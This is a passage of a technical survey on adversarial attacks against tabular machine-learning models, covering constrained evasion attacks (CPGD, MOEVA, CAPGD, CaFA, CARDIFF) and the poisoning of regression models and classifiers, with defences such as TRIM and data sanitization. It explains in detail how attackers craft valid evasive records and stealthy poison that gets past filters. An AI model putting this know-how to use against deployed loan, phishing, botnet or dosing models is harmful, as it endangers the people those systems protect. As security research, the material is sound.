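A change that raises the loss can also raise the penalty. The original CPGD uses only the sign of the combined gradient, so if the loss rises by 3 for each extra open account and the penalty by 1, the combined slope is still positive and the attack keeps adding accounts. The size of the penalty also depends on the features' units. The installment makes up 98% of the altered loan's total penalty mainly because it is measured in dollars, and rescaling the features would change the balance.

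Rules that allow only separate values, such as 36 or 60 months, cause another difficulty. As an attack moves the value from 36 towards 60, the penalty rises until the value passes 48, so small steps tend to lead back to 36. CPGD leaves such non-convex penalties out of the gradient and corrects violations of those rules with a repair function after each step.

### Searching without gradients

Simonetto and colleagues also built a genetic search, MoEvA2, which later papers call MOEVA. It uses the same penalties but needs only the model's output probabilities, so it can attack random forests as well as neural networks:

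1. Fill a population with copies of the original record, which already satisfies the rules.
2. Combine pairs of candidates and randomly change some of their mutable features.
3. Score each candidate separately on the probability of the class the attacker wants to avoid, the distance from the original and the total penalty.
4. Prefer candidates that no other candidate beats on all three scores, and repeat.

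The researchers tested both attacks on neural networks trained on the loans and on CTU, a dataset of university campus network traffic where the task is to detect botnets. The table gives the percentage of original records for which each attack found a valid record within the budget, a misclassified record, and a record that was both.

| Attack | Loans: valid | Loans: misclassified | Loans: both | CTU: valid | CTU: misclassified | CTU: both |
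|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0 | 22.20 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| PGD, then a solver | 2.43 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| CPGD | 61.68 | 22.03 | 9.85 | 0 | 17.57 | 0 |
| MOEVA | 100 | 99.90 | 97.48 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Plain PGD made the model misclassify every botnet record, and every altered record broke the rules. Gurobi, a mathematical solver, then repaired all of these records, but the model no longer misclassified any of them. CPGD did better on loans, where 9.85% of its records were both valid and misclassified. That is below the 13.6% expected from its separate validity and misclassification rates if the two were independent.

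MOEVA succeeded on nearly every record against the neural networks, but against random forests on only 41.5% of loans, 39.3% of malware files, 31.9% of phishing addresses and 5.4% of botnet records.

### CAPGD and the combined attack

In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy blamed CPGD's weak results partly on its fixed schedule of shrinking steps and its single starting point. Their replacement, CAPGD, checks its progress at intervals and halves the step size if the objective rose in fewer than 75% of recent steps, or if its best value has stopped improving. It also uses momentum, weighting the new update by 0.75 and the previous move by 0.25. It runs once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget.

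CAPGD's repair operator handles equations with a single feature on the left. For example, after an attack changes the loan's term to 60 months, the operator calculates the new installment, $222.44, and writes it into the installment column. This repair can push the record outside the perturbation budget. The next iteration then brings the record back within the budget, which can break the equation again.

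The researchers removed these components one at a time. Without the adaptive steps, one medical model's robust accuracy was 42.3%, compared with 10.2% under the full attack. Removing the repair made almost no difference on the phishing and medical data, but on the loan data it raised one model's robust accuracy from 6.3% to 30.4%.

Read literally, the pseudocode returns the record with the highest combined objective, even if that record is invalid, and none of these additions prevents this. For example, a valid record with a loss of 2 has an objective of 2, while an invalid one with a loss of 5 and a penalty of 1 has an objective of 4. If both fool the model, CAPGD returns the invalid one, and the evaluation counts the attack as a failure.

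The constrained adaptive attack (CAA) runs CAPGD on every record, then runs the slower MOEVA on those that CAPGD failed to flip. The next table gives robust accuracy in per cent, counting invalid records as correctly classified. Of the four datasets, URL (legitimate and phishing addresses) has 14 relation constraints, LCLD has 10, CTU has 360, and WIDS (survival of intensive-care patients) has 30. All five models are neural networks for tabular data. TabTransformer and TabNet are transformer-based, RLN learns how strongly to regularize its weights, STG learns which features to use, and VIME trains partly without labels.

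| Dataset | Model | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | TabTransformer | 93.6 | 91.9 | 10.9 | 18.2 | 8.9 |
| URL | RLN | 94.4 | 92.8 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 10.8 |
| URL | VIME | 92.5 | 90.7 | 56.3 | 56.5 | 49.5 |
| URL | STG | 93.3 | 93.3 | 72.6 | 58.2 | 58.0 |
| URL | TabNet | 93.4 | 88.5 | 19.3 | 17.5 | 11.0 |
| LCLD | TabTransformer | 69.5 | 69.5 | 27.1 | 10.7 | 7.9 |
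| LCLD | RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| LCLD | VIME | 67.0 | 67.0 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 |
| LCLD | STG | 66.4 | 66.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| LCLD | TabNet | 67.4 | 67.4 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| CTU | TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| CTU | RLN | 97.8 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| CTU | VIME | 95.1 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 40.8 | 40.8 |
| CTU | STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
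| CTU | TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| WIDS | TabTransformer | 75.5 | 75.2 | 48.0 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| WIDS | RLN | 77.5 | 77.3 | 61.8 | 67.7 | 60.9 |
| WIDS | VIME | 72.3 | 71.5 | 51.4 | 59.4 | 50.3 |
| WIDS | STG | 77.6 | 77.5 | 65.1 | 68.8 | 63.8 |
| WIDS | TabNet | 79.7 | 76.0 | 10.2 | 13.9 | 5.3 |

CAPGD's largest gain over an earlier gradient attack was on URL with TabTransformer, where robust accuracy was 10.9% against CAPGD and 91.9% against CPGD. CAPGD also beat MOEVA on all five WIDS models. Running both attacks is worthwhile because each succeeds on records where the other fails. CAA, which combines them, was up to five times faster than MOEVA alone, but it was 9 to 25 seconds slower on CTU because CAPGD took time there without ever succeeding.

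All of these attacks had an L2 budget of 0.5. If that distance includes one-hot inputs, the attacks could not change any category, because doing so moves the input by 1.41. The table would then mostly describe numeric changes.

### Why the botnet data resisted

CTU's rules come in a few kinds, so the researchers could test each kind separately. Two rules are equations, one for packets sent and one for packets received. Each equation involves 90 features and requires two sums of packet counts to be equal. Another 34 rules limit packet size to 1,500 bytes, and the other 324 require one statistic not to exceed another.

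Either equation alone stopped CAPGD on all five models. The repair operator does not work on these equations because it needs a single feature on the left side, and they have sums on both sides. But with only the packet-size limits enforced, CAPGD reduced VIME's robust accuracy to 0% and TabNet's to 31.4%.

TabNet's robust accuracy also rose with the number of rules the attack had to obey. It was 43.0% with a random tenth of the 324 inequalities, 84.5% with half and 95.3% with all of them.

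MOEVA handles the full set better, but its results depend on how long it runs. Increasing the iterations from the usual 100 to 1,000 reduced robust accuracy on CTU from 94.0% to 0.0% for RLN and from 40.8% to 0.2% for VIME. TabTransformer and STG still resisted the attack. They may be robust, or the search may need some change other than a longer run.

Longer searches can make the attack less effective. On LCLD with TabTransformer, going from 100 to 1,000 iterations raised robust accuracy from 7.9% to 10.5%. The researchers attribute this to MOEVA's three objectives. Because the population is limited in size, the search can discard a successful record in favour of records that balance the objectives differently. With a population ten times larger, the success rate rose steadily.

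### Mining rules from the data

CPGD, CAPGD and MOEVA all need someone to write the rules down. CaFA, the system by Ben-Tov and colleagues, finds them in the training data instead, in the form of denial constraints. A denial constraint names a combination of comparisons that must not hold between two records. For loans, one could read:

$$\neg\,(T = T' \;\wedge\; R = R' \;\wedge\; A < A' \;\wedge\; I > I')$$

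If two loans have the same term and rate, the smaller loan cannot have the larger installment. When CaFA checks an altered record, it takes the second record in the pair from the training data.

Whether such a rule catches the impossible loan depends on the second record. If that record is a $14,000 loan over 60 months at 1% a month, its installment is $311.42. The impossible loan is smaller but has a higher installment, $332.14, so the rule rejects it. If the second record is a $16,000 loan with an installment of $355.91, the impossible loan passes. To keep the mining fast, Ben-Tov and colleagues allowed rules to compare a feature only with the same feature in the other record, so no rule can contain the installment formula.

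The miner allows up to 1% exceptions, so a few faulty records don't eliminate a useful rule. Combining every mined rule with every training record would produce too many checks, so CaFA ranks the rules, favouring short ones that the data support well and rarely violate. In most experiments it kept 5,000 rules with one comparison record each.

An older approach, Valiant's algorithm, starts with every candidate rule of a given form and deletes any that even one observed record breaks. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, illustrate it with two yes/no features. If the only records are one with both features false and one with both true, the surviving rules together require the two features to be equal.

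Ben-Tov and colleagues compared the completeness and soundness of the two kinds of rules on a bank's marketing data. Completeness is the share of real test records that satisfy all the rules. To measure soundness, they broke known rules in valid records and counted how often the mined rules detected the violation.

| Rules | Number of rules | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's constraints | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
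| Denial constraints, smallest set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Denial constraints, chosen set | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Denial constraints, largest set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100.0% |

Valiant's constraints have low soundness largely because of the version that the researchers could feasibly run. Each rule in that version lists one value or range per feature and requires a record to match at least one of them. A record breaks the rule only if it matches none of them, so changing one feature rarely breaks a rule.

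The soundness figures are based on only four known rules, which Deutch and Frost had identified by hand. The researchers also broke the rules with random values, which are often far from valid ones. A gradient attack makes small changes, so its violations may be harder to detect than the 75.1% figure suggests.

### Projecting with a solver

CaFA first causes a misclassification with TabPGD, its tabular version of PGD, usually combined with CWL0 to limit how many features change. It then repairs the result with Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical formulas. CaFA lets Z3 change some features and holds the rest at their attacked values, starting with the features that the rules restrict least. A binary search finds the smallest number of features Z3 needs to be able to change, up to half of all features.

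Given the exact rules, the Z3 solver could repair the altered loan by changing only the installment and the number of open accounts. It would fail if the budget did not allow a $110 change in the installment. The solver also does not take the model into account, so a repair can restore the original prediction.

On the phishing data, projection raised the share of records that satisfied the mined rules from 49.6% to 93.3%, but the share that fooled the network fell from 94.0% to 63.5%. The next table gives the feasible success rates, in per cent, of attacks on ordinary neural networks. Both CPGD and MOEVA had access to the mined rules.

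| Dataset | TabPGD | TabPGD with solver | TabPGD and CWL0 | TabPGD and CWL0 with solver | CPGD | MOEVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 19.3 | 67.0 | 47.4 | 58.5 | 3.4 | 43.5 |
| Bank | 9.9 | 28.4 | 16.0 | 27.3 | 10.9 | 8.8 |
| Adult | 16.3 | 32.5 | 20.4 | 32.4 | 25.4 | 20.5 |

CWL0 helped on all three datasets before projection, presumably because changing fewer features disturbs fewer of the relations between them, but this advantage disappeared after projection. The solver also depends on a good starting point, since plain PGD followed by the same solver reached only 2.3% on phishing, 14.1% on the bank data and 8.5% on Adult.

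### Moving dependent features together

An attack can avoid some repairs by changing linked features together. For a loan, the attacker would choose a new amount and recalculate the installment before testing the record. Chernikova and Oprea's FENCE attack works this way. Their engineered features are the basis of the CTU dataset.

Moving features together can also reverse the best direction. For a 36-month loan at 1%, raising the amount by $1,000 raises the installment by $33.21. Suppose the loss rises by 0.5 for each extra $1,000 borrowed but falls by 0.02 for each extra dollar of installment. The consistent change then alters the loss by

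$$0.5 - 0.02 \times 33.21 \approx -0.16$$

An attack that accounts for the amount alone will raise it, even though a valid increase makes the attack less effective. CAPGD can do this because it takes a step before recalculating the installment.

The drawback is that someone has to specify which features depend on which, and how. Simonetto and colleagues argue that this attack, like others built for one domain, would need drastic changes throughout to work in another. They designed their rule language so that a user would only have to supply the rules.

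### Refinement with a diffusion model

In *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories*, Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues (2025) use a diffusion model trained on the data to pull altered records back towards valid ones. The model learns to remove noise from examples, so its denoising steps tend to make an unusual record more typical. Their method, CARDIFF, alternates several PGD steps with several denoising steps.

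After each denoising step, CARDIFF also moves the record to reduce Φ, the sum of the squared violations. If *δ* is the direction of length 1 in which Φ falls fastest, and *r* points from the current record to the diffusion model's estimate of a clean one, the size of the move is

$$\gamma = \frac{r \cdot \delta + \lambda\,\Phi\,\lVert\nabla\Phi\rVert}{1 + \lambda\,\lVert\nabla\Phi\rVert^2}$$

A larger *λ* gives more weight to the rules. The researchers found that a *λ* near zero usually worked well, which makes *γ* roughly *r* · *δ*. They describe the correction as softer when the two directions disagree, but in that case the formula gives a negative *γ*, which would increase the violation.

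They tested CARDIFF on a version of the loan data with six relation constraints.

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Average violation Φ |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.6% | 29.9 |
| CPGD | 51.4% | 14.3 |
| CAPGD | 30.8% | 157.8 |
| CARDIFF | 39.8% | 1.8 |

CARDIFF's average violation is about 86 times smaller than CAPGD's, although CAPGD fooled the model more often. This does not show that CARDIFF produced more valid records, because Φ squares each violation and a few large ones can dominate the average. If 99 records in 100 were valid and the other had an installment off by $126, the average would be about 159, close to CAPGD's figure.

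A record is valid only if Φ is zero, apart from rounding error, so an average of 1.8 does not establish validity. The researchers do not report how many records satisfied all six rules, so there is no feasible success rate to compare with those of CAPGD or CaFA. Plain PGD lowered accuracy substantially while breaking the rules, so their robust accuracies also appear to count errors on invalid records.

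CARDIFF needs penalties with usable gradients, so rules that depend on categories or discrete choices first need a smooth approximation. It can also converge to a poor solution if the starting record is too far from the data.

### Do constraints protect a model?

Sheatsley and colleagues argue that domains with such rules are naturally more robust than images. In their experiments on network intrusion and phishing data, up to 82% of the records produced by leading attacks broke the learned rules, and enforcing those rules raised the model's accuracy by up to 34%. They used the least restrictive rules that Valiant's algorithm could learn, to give the attacker as much freedom as possible.

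With the same kind of rules, Ben-Tov and colleagues' CaFA achieved a feasible success rate of 87.6% on phishing data, compared with the 60.0% that Sheatsley's group had reported for each of its two attacks. CaFA's rate was 87.8% on the bank data and 83.2% on Adult. Even a tuned version of plain PGD followed by projection reached 67.1% on phishing, so much of the robustness in the earlier study was probably due to weak attacks.

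The comparison is not exact. Sheatsley's group had not released its code, so Ben-Tov and colleagues rebuilt its PGD attack and got 32.4% instead of 60.0%. They also used a different method to group numeric values into ranges, so the mined rules may differ.

Valiant's constraints caught only 7.9% of the deliberate violations on the bank data, so an attack's success under them doesn't show how much protection stricter constraints would give. CaFA's results suggest that stricter constraints do make attacks harder. As the mined rules for the bank data improved from 13% to 80% on F1, a score that combines completeness and soundness, feasible success fell from about 78% to about 30%.

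In principle, adding a correct rule cannot help the attacker, because it only removes records from the permitted set. The dispute is about how many successful records remain, and a failed attack gives only a lower bound on that number. For example, RLN's robust accuracy on CTU fell from 94.0% to zero when the attack used ten times as many search iterations.

Simonetto and colleagues also tested a defence that adds new features calculated from existing ones with non-convex formulas. They found it as effective as retraining the model on attacked records. But an attacker who knows the formula can recalculate the new feature after every change, much as CAPGD's repair operator recalculates an installment. The defence therefore needs testing against an attack that does this.

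Rules protect a deployed model only if something enforces them. Software that calculates the installment itself will never pass the impossible loan to the model. If the applicant or another program can submit every value directly and nothing checks them, the model will classify the impossible record like any other.

### Mined rules and real objects

Ben-Tov and colleagues' trial on 11 real phishing pages also tested whether records that satisfy the mined rules can exist. The best variants of their attack evaded the detector on six of the 11 pages (about 55%). Adding the mined constraints did not improve on TabPGD with CWL0 alone, but each page changes the rate by nine percentage points, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

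The researchers traced the failures to gaps in the mined rules. The rules included obvious relations, such as the number of digits in an address not exceeding its length, but missed subtler ones between the shares of different kinds of links. Z3 could therefore produce a record that satisfied every mined rule but described a page that nobody could build.

Mined rules can also reject records that are possible. The chosen sets rejected 4.6% of the unaltered test records from the phishing data, 11.7% from the bank data and 15.3% from Adult. Even one of the four hand-identified rules for the bank data has this problem. It requires every client in an administrative job to have a secondary education, which describes the bank's sample but isn't a real limit on people. An evaluation would count an attack that reports a university degree for such a client as infeasible, although an applicant could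 easily write that on a form.

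## Poisoning that degrades a model: optimizing training records within their domains

In poisoning, changing a training record also changes the model that learns from it. This section covers availability attacks, which make predictions worse on ordinary records in general.

### A gradient through the fitted model

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, write poisoning as a problem with two levels. The attacker chooses a set of poison records, and the defender then fits a model to those records and the clean ones together:

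$$\max_{D_p}\; W(D', \theta^*) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; L(D_{\text{clean}} \cup D_p,\, \theta)$$

*D*ₚ is the set of poison records, *L* the training loss and *θ*\* the fitted parameters. *W* is the error that the attacker wants to raise, measured on a set *D′* of clean records. The poison records affect *W* only through *θ*\*.

To improve a poison record *x*_c step by step, the attacker has to know how the fitted parameters respond when *x*_c moves. At the fitted parameters, the gradient of the training loss is zero. It is zero again after the attacker has moved the record slightly and the defender has refitted the model. The effects of these two changes on the gradient must therefore cancel, which gives

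$$\frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial x_c} = -H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \theta\,\partial x_c}$$

where *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters.

Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, has a simple version of this formula. Without an intercept, it minimizes Σ(*w*·*xᵢ* − *yᵢ*)² + *λ*‖*w*‖² over all the training records, clean and poison. Setting the gradient to zero and differentiating with respect to *x*_c gives

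$$\nabla_{x_c} W = -\big(r_c I + w x_c^{\top}\big)\,A^{-1}\,\nabla_w W, \qquad A = \sum_i x_i x_i^{\top} + \lambda I$$

Here *r*_c = *w*·*x*_c − *y*_c is the poison record's residual, the model's prediction for the record minus its label. A record's effect on the weights is proportional to both its feature values and its residual. Changing the feature values also changes the residual, so the bracket has two terms. The matrix *A*⁻¹ accounts for how much the other records limit changes in the weights.

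The evasion gradient treats *w* as fixed. For the squared error on the same record, it is only 2*r*_c*w*, which does not include *A* or the error on other records. Changing the record along this gradient increases the model's error on that record, but training on the changed record does not always make the model worse.

### One feature and one poison record

Suppose a model predicts a label *y* as *wx*, with a single feature *x* and no intercept or penalty. The clean records (0.2, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1) give a slope of 1. If the attacker adds a record with label 0, the slope becomes

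$$w = \frac{1.29}{1.29 + x^2}$$

where 1.29 is the sum of the squared clean values. At *x* = 0.5, the slope is 0.838 and the gradient of the mean squared error on the clean records is 0.076, so the attacker should raise *x*. A step size of 10 moves it to 1.26. If the feature's domain is 0 to 1, clipping then returns it to 1. The table compares this attack with some alternatives.

| Poison record (*x*, *y*) | Fitted slope | Mean squared error on clean records |
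|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.838 | 0.011 |
| (1, 0) | 0.563 | 0.082 |
| (10, 0) | 0.013 | 0.419 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (0.43, 1) | 1.166 | 0.012 |

The numeric bound limits the damage. A record at *x* = 10 would flatten the line almost completely, while the worst record inside the domain leaves more than half of the slope. The attacker would need 100 records at *x* = 1 to match one record at *x* = 10, because the slope depends on the sum of the squared values. The bound no longer protects the model if the defender computes the feature's range from the poisoned training data, since the observed maximum is then 10.

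The two rows with label 1 show how the evasion gradient can mislead a poisoner. At *x* = 0.3, the evasion gradient points down towards 0, where the model's error on the poison record is largest, but a record at 0 has no effect on the slope. The poisoning gradient points up towards 0.43, where the slope reaches its maximum. That point is well inside the domain, so pushing every value to a bound does not always give the strongest attack.

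### Gradient poisoning of regression models

Jagielski and colleagues used this gradient to attack four kinds of linear regression, including ridge regression and LASSO, which penalizes the absolute sizes of the weights. They scaled every feature and label to between 0 and 1. Their attack works as follows:

1. Copy random training records and replace each label *y* with 1 − *y*, or with 1 − *y* rounded to 0 or 1.
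2. Fit the model to the clean and poison records.
3. Move one poison record along the gradient, keeping its values between 0 and 1.
4. Refit the model and go on to the next poison record.
5. Repeat until a full pass barely changes the attacker's objective.

Earlier gradient attacks on classifiers kept the label fixed because a class cannot change gradually. Jagielski and colleagues attacked regression models, whose labels are continuous, so their attack also moves the label along its own gradient. They tested it on three datasets that mix numeric and categorical features, using 1,400 records from each.

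| Dataset | Value to predict | Features | Columns after one-hot encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | Dose of warfarin, a blood thinner | 67 | 167 |
| Loans | Interest rate | 75 | 89 |
| House prices | Sale price | 81 | 275 |

On the house data, an attack adapted from earlier work on classifiers raised LASSO's mean squared error to 0.054 when 20% of the training records were poison. An attack that also optimized the labels, and measured the damage on separate validation records, raised it to 0.369, so a typical prediction was wrong by about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was already that high with 12% poison. Across all the experiments, poisoning raised the error to at most 155.7 times that of the unpoisoned model.

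The health data give these errors a practical meaning. With 20% poison, LASSO's predicted warfarin dose changed by at least 93% for three quarters of the patients, by at least 139% for half of them and by at least 359% for a tenth. (The text describes some of these figures as averages, but the table they come from lists quantiles.)

These results are weaker evidence about valid records, because the attack treats each one-hot column as a number between 0 and 1, so a house can be 0.4 in one neighbourhood and 0.7 in another. Jagielski and colleagues also built a faster attack, StatP, which draws records from a normal distribution with the same means and covariances as the training data, then rounds every feature to 0 or 1. If a feature had 14 equally common categories, each of its one-hot columns would round to 1 only 4.8% of the time. Records would have 0.67 active categories on average, so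 at least a third of them would have none.

Checking the encoding before training would remove such records. Jagielski and colleagues don't report how much of the damage would remain, so their error increases are best read as results for numeric columns with bounded values.

The attacks do not need the exact training data. Poison computed on a substitute dataset caused between 0.48 and 1.78 times as much error as the original attack, and in most cases close to the same amount.

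### TRIM and attacks with small residuals

The same study proposed a defence called TRIM, which tries to fit the model without the poison records. Suppose the defender knows that *n* of the training records are clean, but not which ones. TRIM fits the model to a random subset of *n* records, finds the *n* records with the smallest residuals under that model, and refits the model to those. It repeats the last two steps until the loss stops changing.

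In the slope example with the poison record (1, 0), TRIM keeps three of the four records. If the first subset contains all three clean records, the slope is 1 and the poison record stays out. If the subset leaves out (0.2, 0.2) or (0.5, 0.5), the poison record has the largest residual, so TRIM removes it in the next round. But if the subset leaves out (1, 1), the slope is 0.225 and (1, 1) has the largest residual. TRIM then stops with the poison record still in the training set, and the model is worse than the undefended one, whose slope is 0.563.

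Jagielski and colleagues prove that TRIM always stops, but not that it finds the best subset. If it does find that subset, the model's error on a share of at least 1 − *α* of the clean records is at most 1/(1 − *α*) times the original training loss, where *α* is the ratio of poison records to clean ones. This bound does not cover the remaining clean records. When poison makes up 20% of the whole training set, *α* is 0.25 and the factor is 1.33.

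In the experiments, TRIM did much better than this guarantee requires. For ridge regression and LASSO, it kept the error within 1% of the unpoisoned model's on all three datasets and took about 0.02 seconds. The alternative defenses were unreliable. On the house data, the attack increased ridge regression's error 60-fold. Huber regression, a standard method for data with outliers, made the error another 3.3 times larger, and RANSAC, which fits models to random subsets, left it at 4.7 times the unpoisoned model's.

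The attack was easy for TRIM to detect, however, because it was not designed to avoid detection. Its labels usually started at 0 or 1, far from the original values, which tends to produce the large residuals that TRIM looks for. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker a second objective, reducing the risk of detection. The resulting attack uses more poison records and changes each one less.

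The slope example shows why this works. If the attacker adds two records at (1, 0.7) instead of one at (1, 0), the slope falls only to 0.818. But each poison record now has a residual of 0.118, while the clean record (1, 1) has a residual of 0.182, so a filter that removes the record with the largest residual will remove the clean one.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues report that their attacks bypass existing defences, even though the attacker doesn't know which defence is in use. In some cases, a defended model did worse than an undefended one. They also criticize most of these defences for requiring the defender to know the share of poison records in advance. Their own defence, BayesClean, doesn't require this and rejects records according to the uncertainty of a Bayesian linear model's predictions. It improved on the earlier defences when the attack was stealthy and there were many poison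 records.

### Integer features and data sanitization

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, attacked classifiers whose defenders remove suspicious records before training, a practice called data sanitization. Their Enron dataset of spam and ordinary emails represents each message by 5,116 word counts, which must be non-negative integers.

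The attack first lets the counts take fractional values. It then randomly rounds each value up with a probability equal to its fractional part, and down otherwise. A count of 2.3 has a 30% chance of becoming 3 and a 70% chance of becoming 2, so its expected value is still 2.3.

Randomized rounding preserves the average but moves individual records away from it. If *fᵢ* is the fractional part of feature *i*, the expected squared distance between the rounded record *x̂* and the centre *μ* of its class is

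$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{x} - \mu \rVert^2 = \lVert x - \mu \rVert^2 + \sum_i f_i (1 - f_i)$$

Suppose 1,000 words each have an average count of 0.1 in a class, and the attack places a poison record exactly at the class's centre. Its distance from the centre is 0 before rounding, but the expected squared distance afterwards is 1,000 × 0.09, or 90. The rounded record typically lies about 9.5 from the centre, so a defence that removes distant records may catch it.

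Koh and colleagues deal with this by limiting the expected squared distance after rounding instead of the distance before it. As a feature's unrounded value moves between two neighbouring integers, the expected square of its rounded value changes linearly, so the attack can express the limit as linear constraints. In practice, these constraints also tend to produce nearly whole numbers, so rounding changes them less. The limit applies on average, so an unlucky rounding can still push a record over the threshold.

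Rounding also scatters the poison records, so a detector that flags records without close neighbours can catch them. The attack therefore creates fewer distinct records and includes each one two or three times.

The defender in the experiments trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that looks for a wide margin between two classes. Koh and colleagues ran five sanitization methods separately, each removing 5% of the records in each class. The methods measured:

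- the distance to the class centre
- the distance to the class centre along the line between the two centres
- the loss under a model trained on all the data
- the distance from the main directions of variation in the data
- the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour.

The researchers count an attack as successful only if it raises the test error against all five. On Enron, poison equal to 1% of the clean data raised the error from 3% to 13%, and poison equal to 3% raised it to more than 20% (the text gives 21% and a caption 23%). Without the constraint on expected distance, the attack raised the error by a few percentage points less. A basic version, which also lacked the concentrated records and a smoothed loss, never raised the error above 10%.

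This attacker was powerful because it knew the clean training data, the training procedure and even the test set. The same attack still barely affected a classifier of handwritten digits, so the damage also depends heavily on the dataset.

Koh and colleagues also prove that an attacker of such a classifier, or of logistic regression, needs only two distinct poison records, one per class, repeated as often as necessary. The proof assumes that the permitted records in each class form a convex set, so the average of any two permitted records is also permitted. Categorical features break this assumption, and the theorem also allows fractional copies of a record. It therefore describes the relaxed problem more accurately than the one the attacker must finally solve.

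The rounding rule also fails for one-hot columns. If a feature's three entries are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and each is independently rounded to 1 with that probability, exactly one category is active only 47% of the time. Drawing a single category with those probabilities would preserve the averages and always produce a valid category. Koh and colleagues had no categorical features to test this on.

### Categories as exactly-one constraints

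Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Poisoning Attacks Against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features*, make the categories part of the optimization problem. Numeric features can take any value between 0 and 1. For poison record *k* and categorical feature *j*, the one-hot entries have to satisfy

$$\sum_{i} b_{kji} = 1, \qquad b_{kji} \in \{0, 1\}$$

Every permitted solution therefore has exactly one active category. The attacker maximizes the mean squared error on the clean training records, and the defender fits a ridge regression to the clean and poison records together. As in the gradient derivation, the condition that the training gradient is zero can replace the defender's problem, which reduces the two-level optimization problem to a single level.

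The resulting problem is still very hard to solve exactly. The zero-gradient condition contains products of unknown weights with one or two unknown feature values, so the problem can have many local optima. The categorical features add to the difficulty, since 12 poison records with 19 categorical features of five categories each allow about 10¹⁵⁹ combinations.

The solver Gurobi found the optimum only for toy problems with one poison record and at most two features of each type. With up to three records, it improved its solutions slowly, and its first ones were no better than those from optimizing the numeric features alone. On larger problems, it made no progress beyond its first relaxation.

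To help the solver, Guedes-Ayala and colleagues derive limits on the regression weights and the intercept. The intercept limit needs correcting before anyone uses it to certify an optimum, because it assumes that the intercept equals the average label, which is true only if the features have a mean of zero. In the slope example, the three clean records have an average label of 0.57 but the best-fitting line has an intercept of 0, so a solver that enforced the published limit would rule out the correct fit.

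Their practical attack alternates between the two kinds of feature:

1. Copy random training records and set each label to 1 − *y*, rounded to 0 or 1.
2. Optimize the numeric features in batches with a local solver, holding the categories and the other poison records fixed.
3. For each poison record, build one candidate from the highest-weighted category of every categorical feature and another from the lowest-weighted categories.
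4. Choose the candidate whose prediction is further from the record's label, and keep it if it raises the error on the clean data.
5. Refit the model after each accepted change, then optimize the numeric features again.

Suppose a poison record has the label 0, and its numeric features and the intercept contribute 0.50 to the prediction. If the highest category weights are 0.10 and 0.08 and the lowest are −0.05 and −0.06, the candidate with the highest weights has a prediction of 0.68 and the one with the lowest has 0.39. The attack tries the candidate with the highest weights because its prediction is further from 0.

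This rule takes little computation because it examines only two of the possible combinations, but it ranks them by the model's error on the poison record. This is the evasion criterion, and it led to a harmless record in the slope example. Checking the error on the clean data prevents the attack from accepting a change that weakens the poison, but it doesn't find better combinations that the attack never tried.

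The experiments used 300 training records each from the House Price dataset, which has 35 numeric and 19 categorical features, and the Healthcare dataset, which has 3 numeric and 38 categorical features. The baseline is an earlier method by Şuvak and colleagues that optimizes only the numeric features. The table gives the mean squared error on unseen test records, averaged over ten runs.

| Poisoning rate | House Price: numeric only | House Price: with categories | Increase | Healthcare: numeric only | Healthcare: with categories | Increase |
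|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.0118 | 0.0125 | 5.2% | 0.0041 | 0.0042 | 3.6% |
| 8% | 0.0154 | 0.0163 | 6.0% | 0.0073 | 0.0075 | 2.7% |
| 12% | 0.0191 | 0.0201 | 5.5% | 0.0122 | 0.0124 | 1.9% |
| 16% | 0.0241 | 0.0251 | 4.0% | 0.0183 | 0.0186 | 1.5% |
| 20% | 0.0290 | 0.0304 | 4.6% | 0.0254 | 0.0257 | 1.2% |

The new attack was stronger in every row, but its gains are small compared with the effect of adding more poison. Doubling the poison from 4% to 8% raised the House Price error by 30%, even with the categories unchanged.

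The new attack also gains from including all the poison records from the start, whereas Şuvak's method adds them in batches and ignores those it has not yet added. In a separate comparison on House Price, this change alone raised the training error by 1.7 to 6.0%. The full attack raised it by 4.9 to 8.8%, so flipping the categories and optimizing the numeric features a second time added roughly 2 to 3.5 percentage points.

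On Healthcare, the change in batching made a difference of at most 0.03%, so most of the gain there probably comes from the categories. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues suggest that their algorithm works less well on data with few numeric features. The breakdown supports a narrower conclusion, that better numeric optimization helps little on such data but category flipping still helps.

The attack's advantage also depends on the ridge penalty, which the researchers normally chose by cross-validation on the clean data. With a smaller penalty of 0.1, the advantage on House Price test data grew to between 11% and 31%. This compares two attacks on the same model, so it does not establish that a larger penalty protects the defender. Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularization can make a classifier more vulnerable, because the model is less able to fit the small group of poison records separately.

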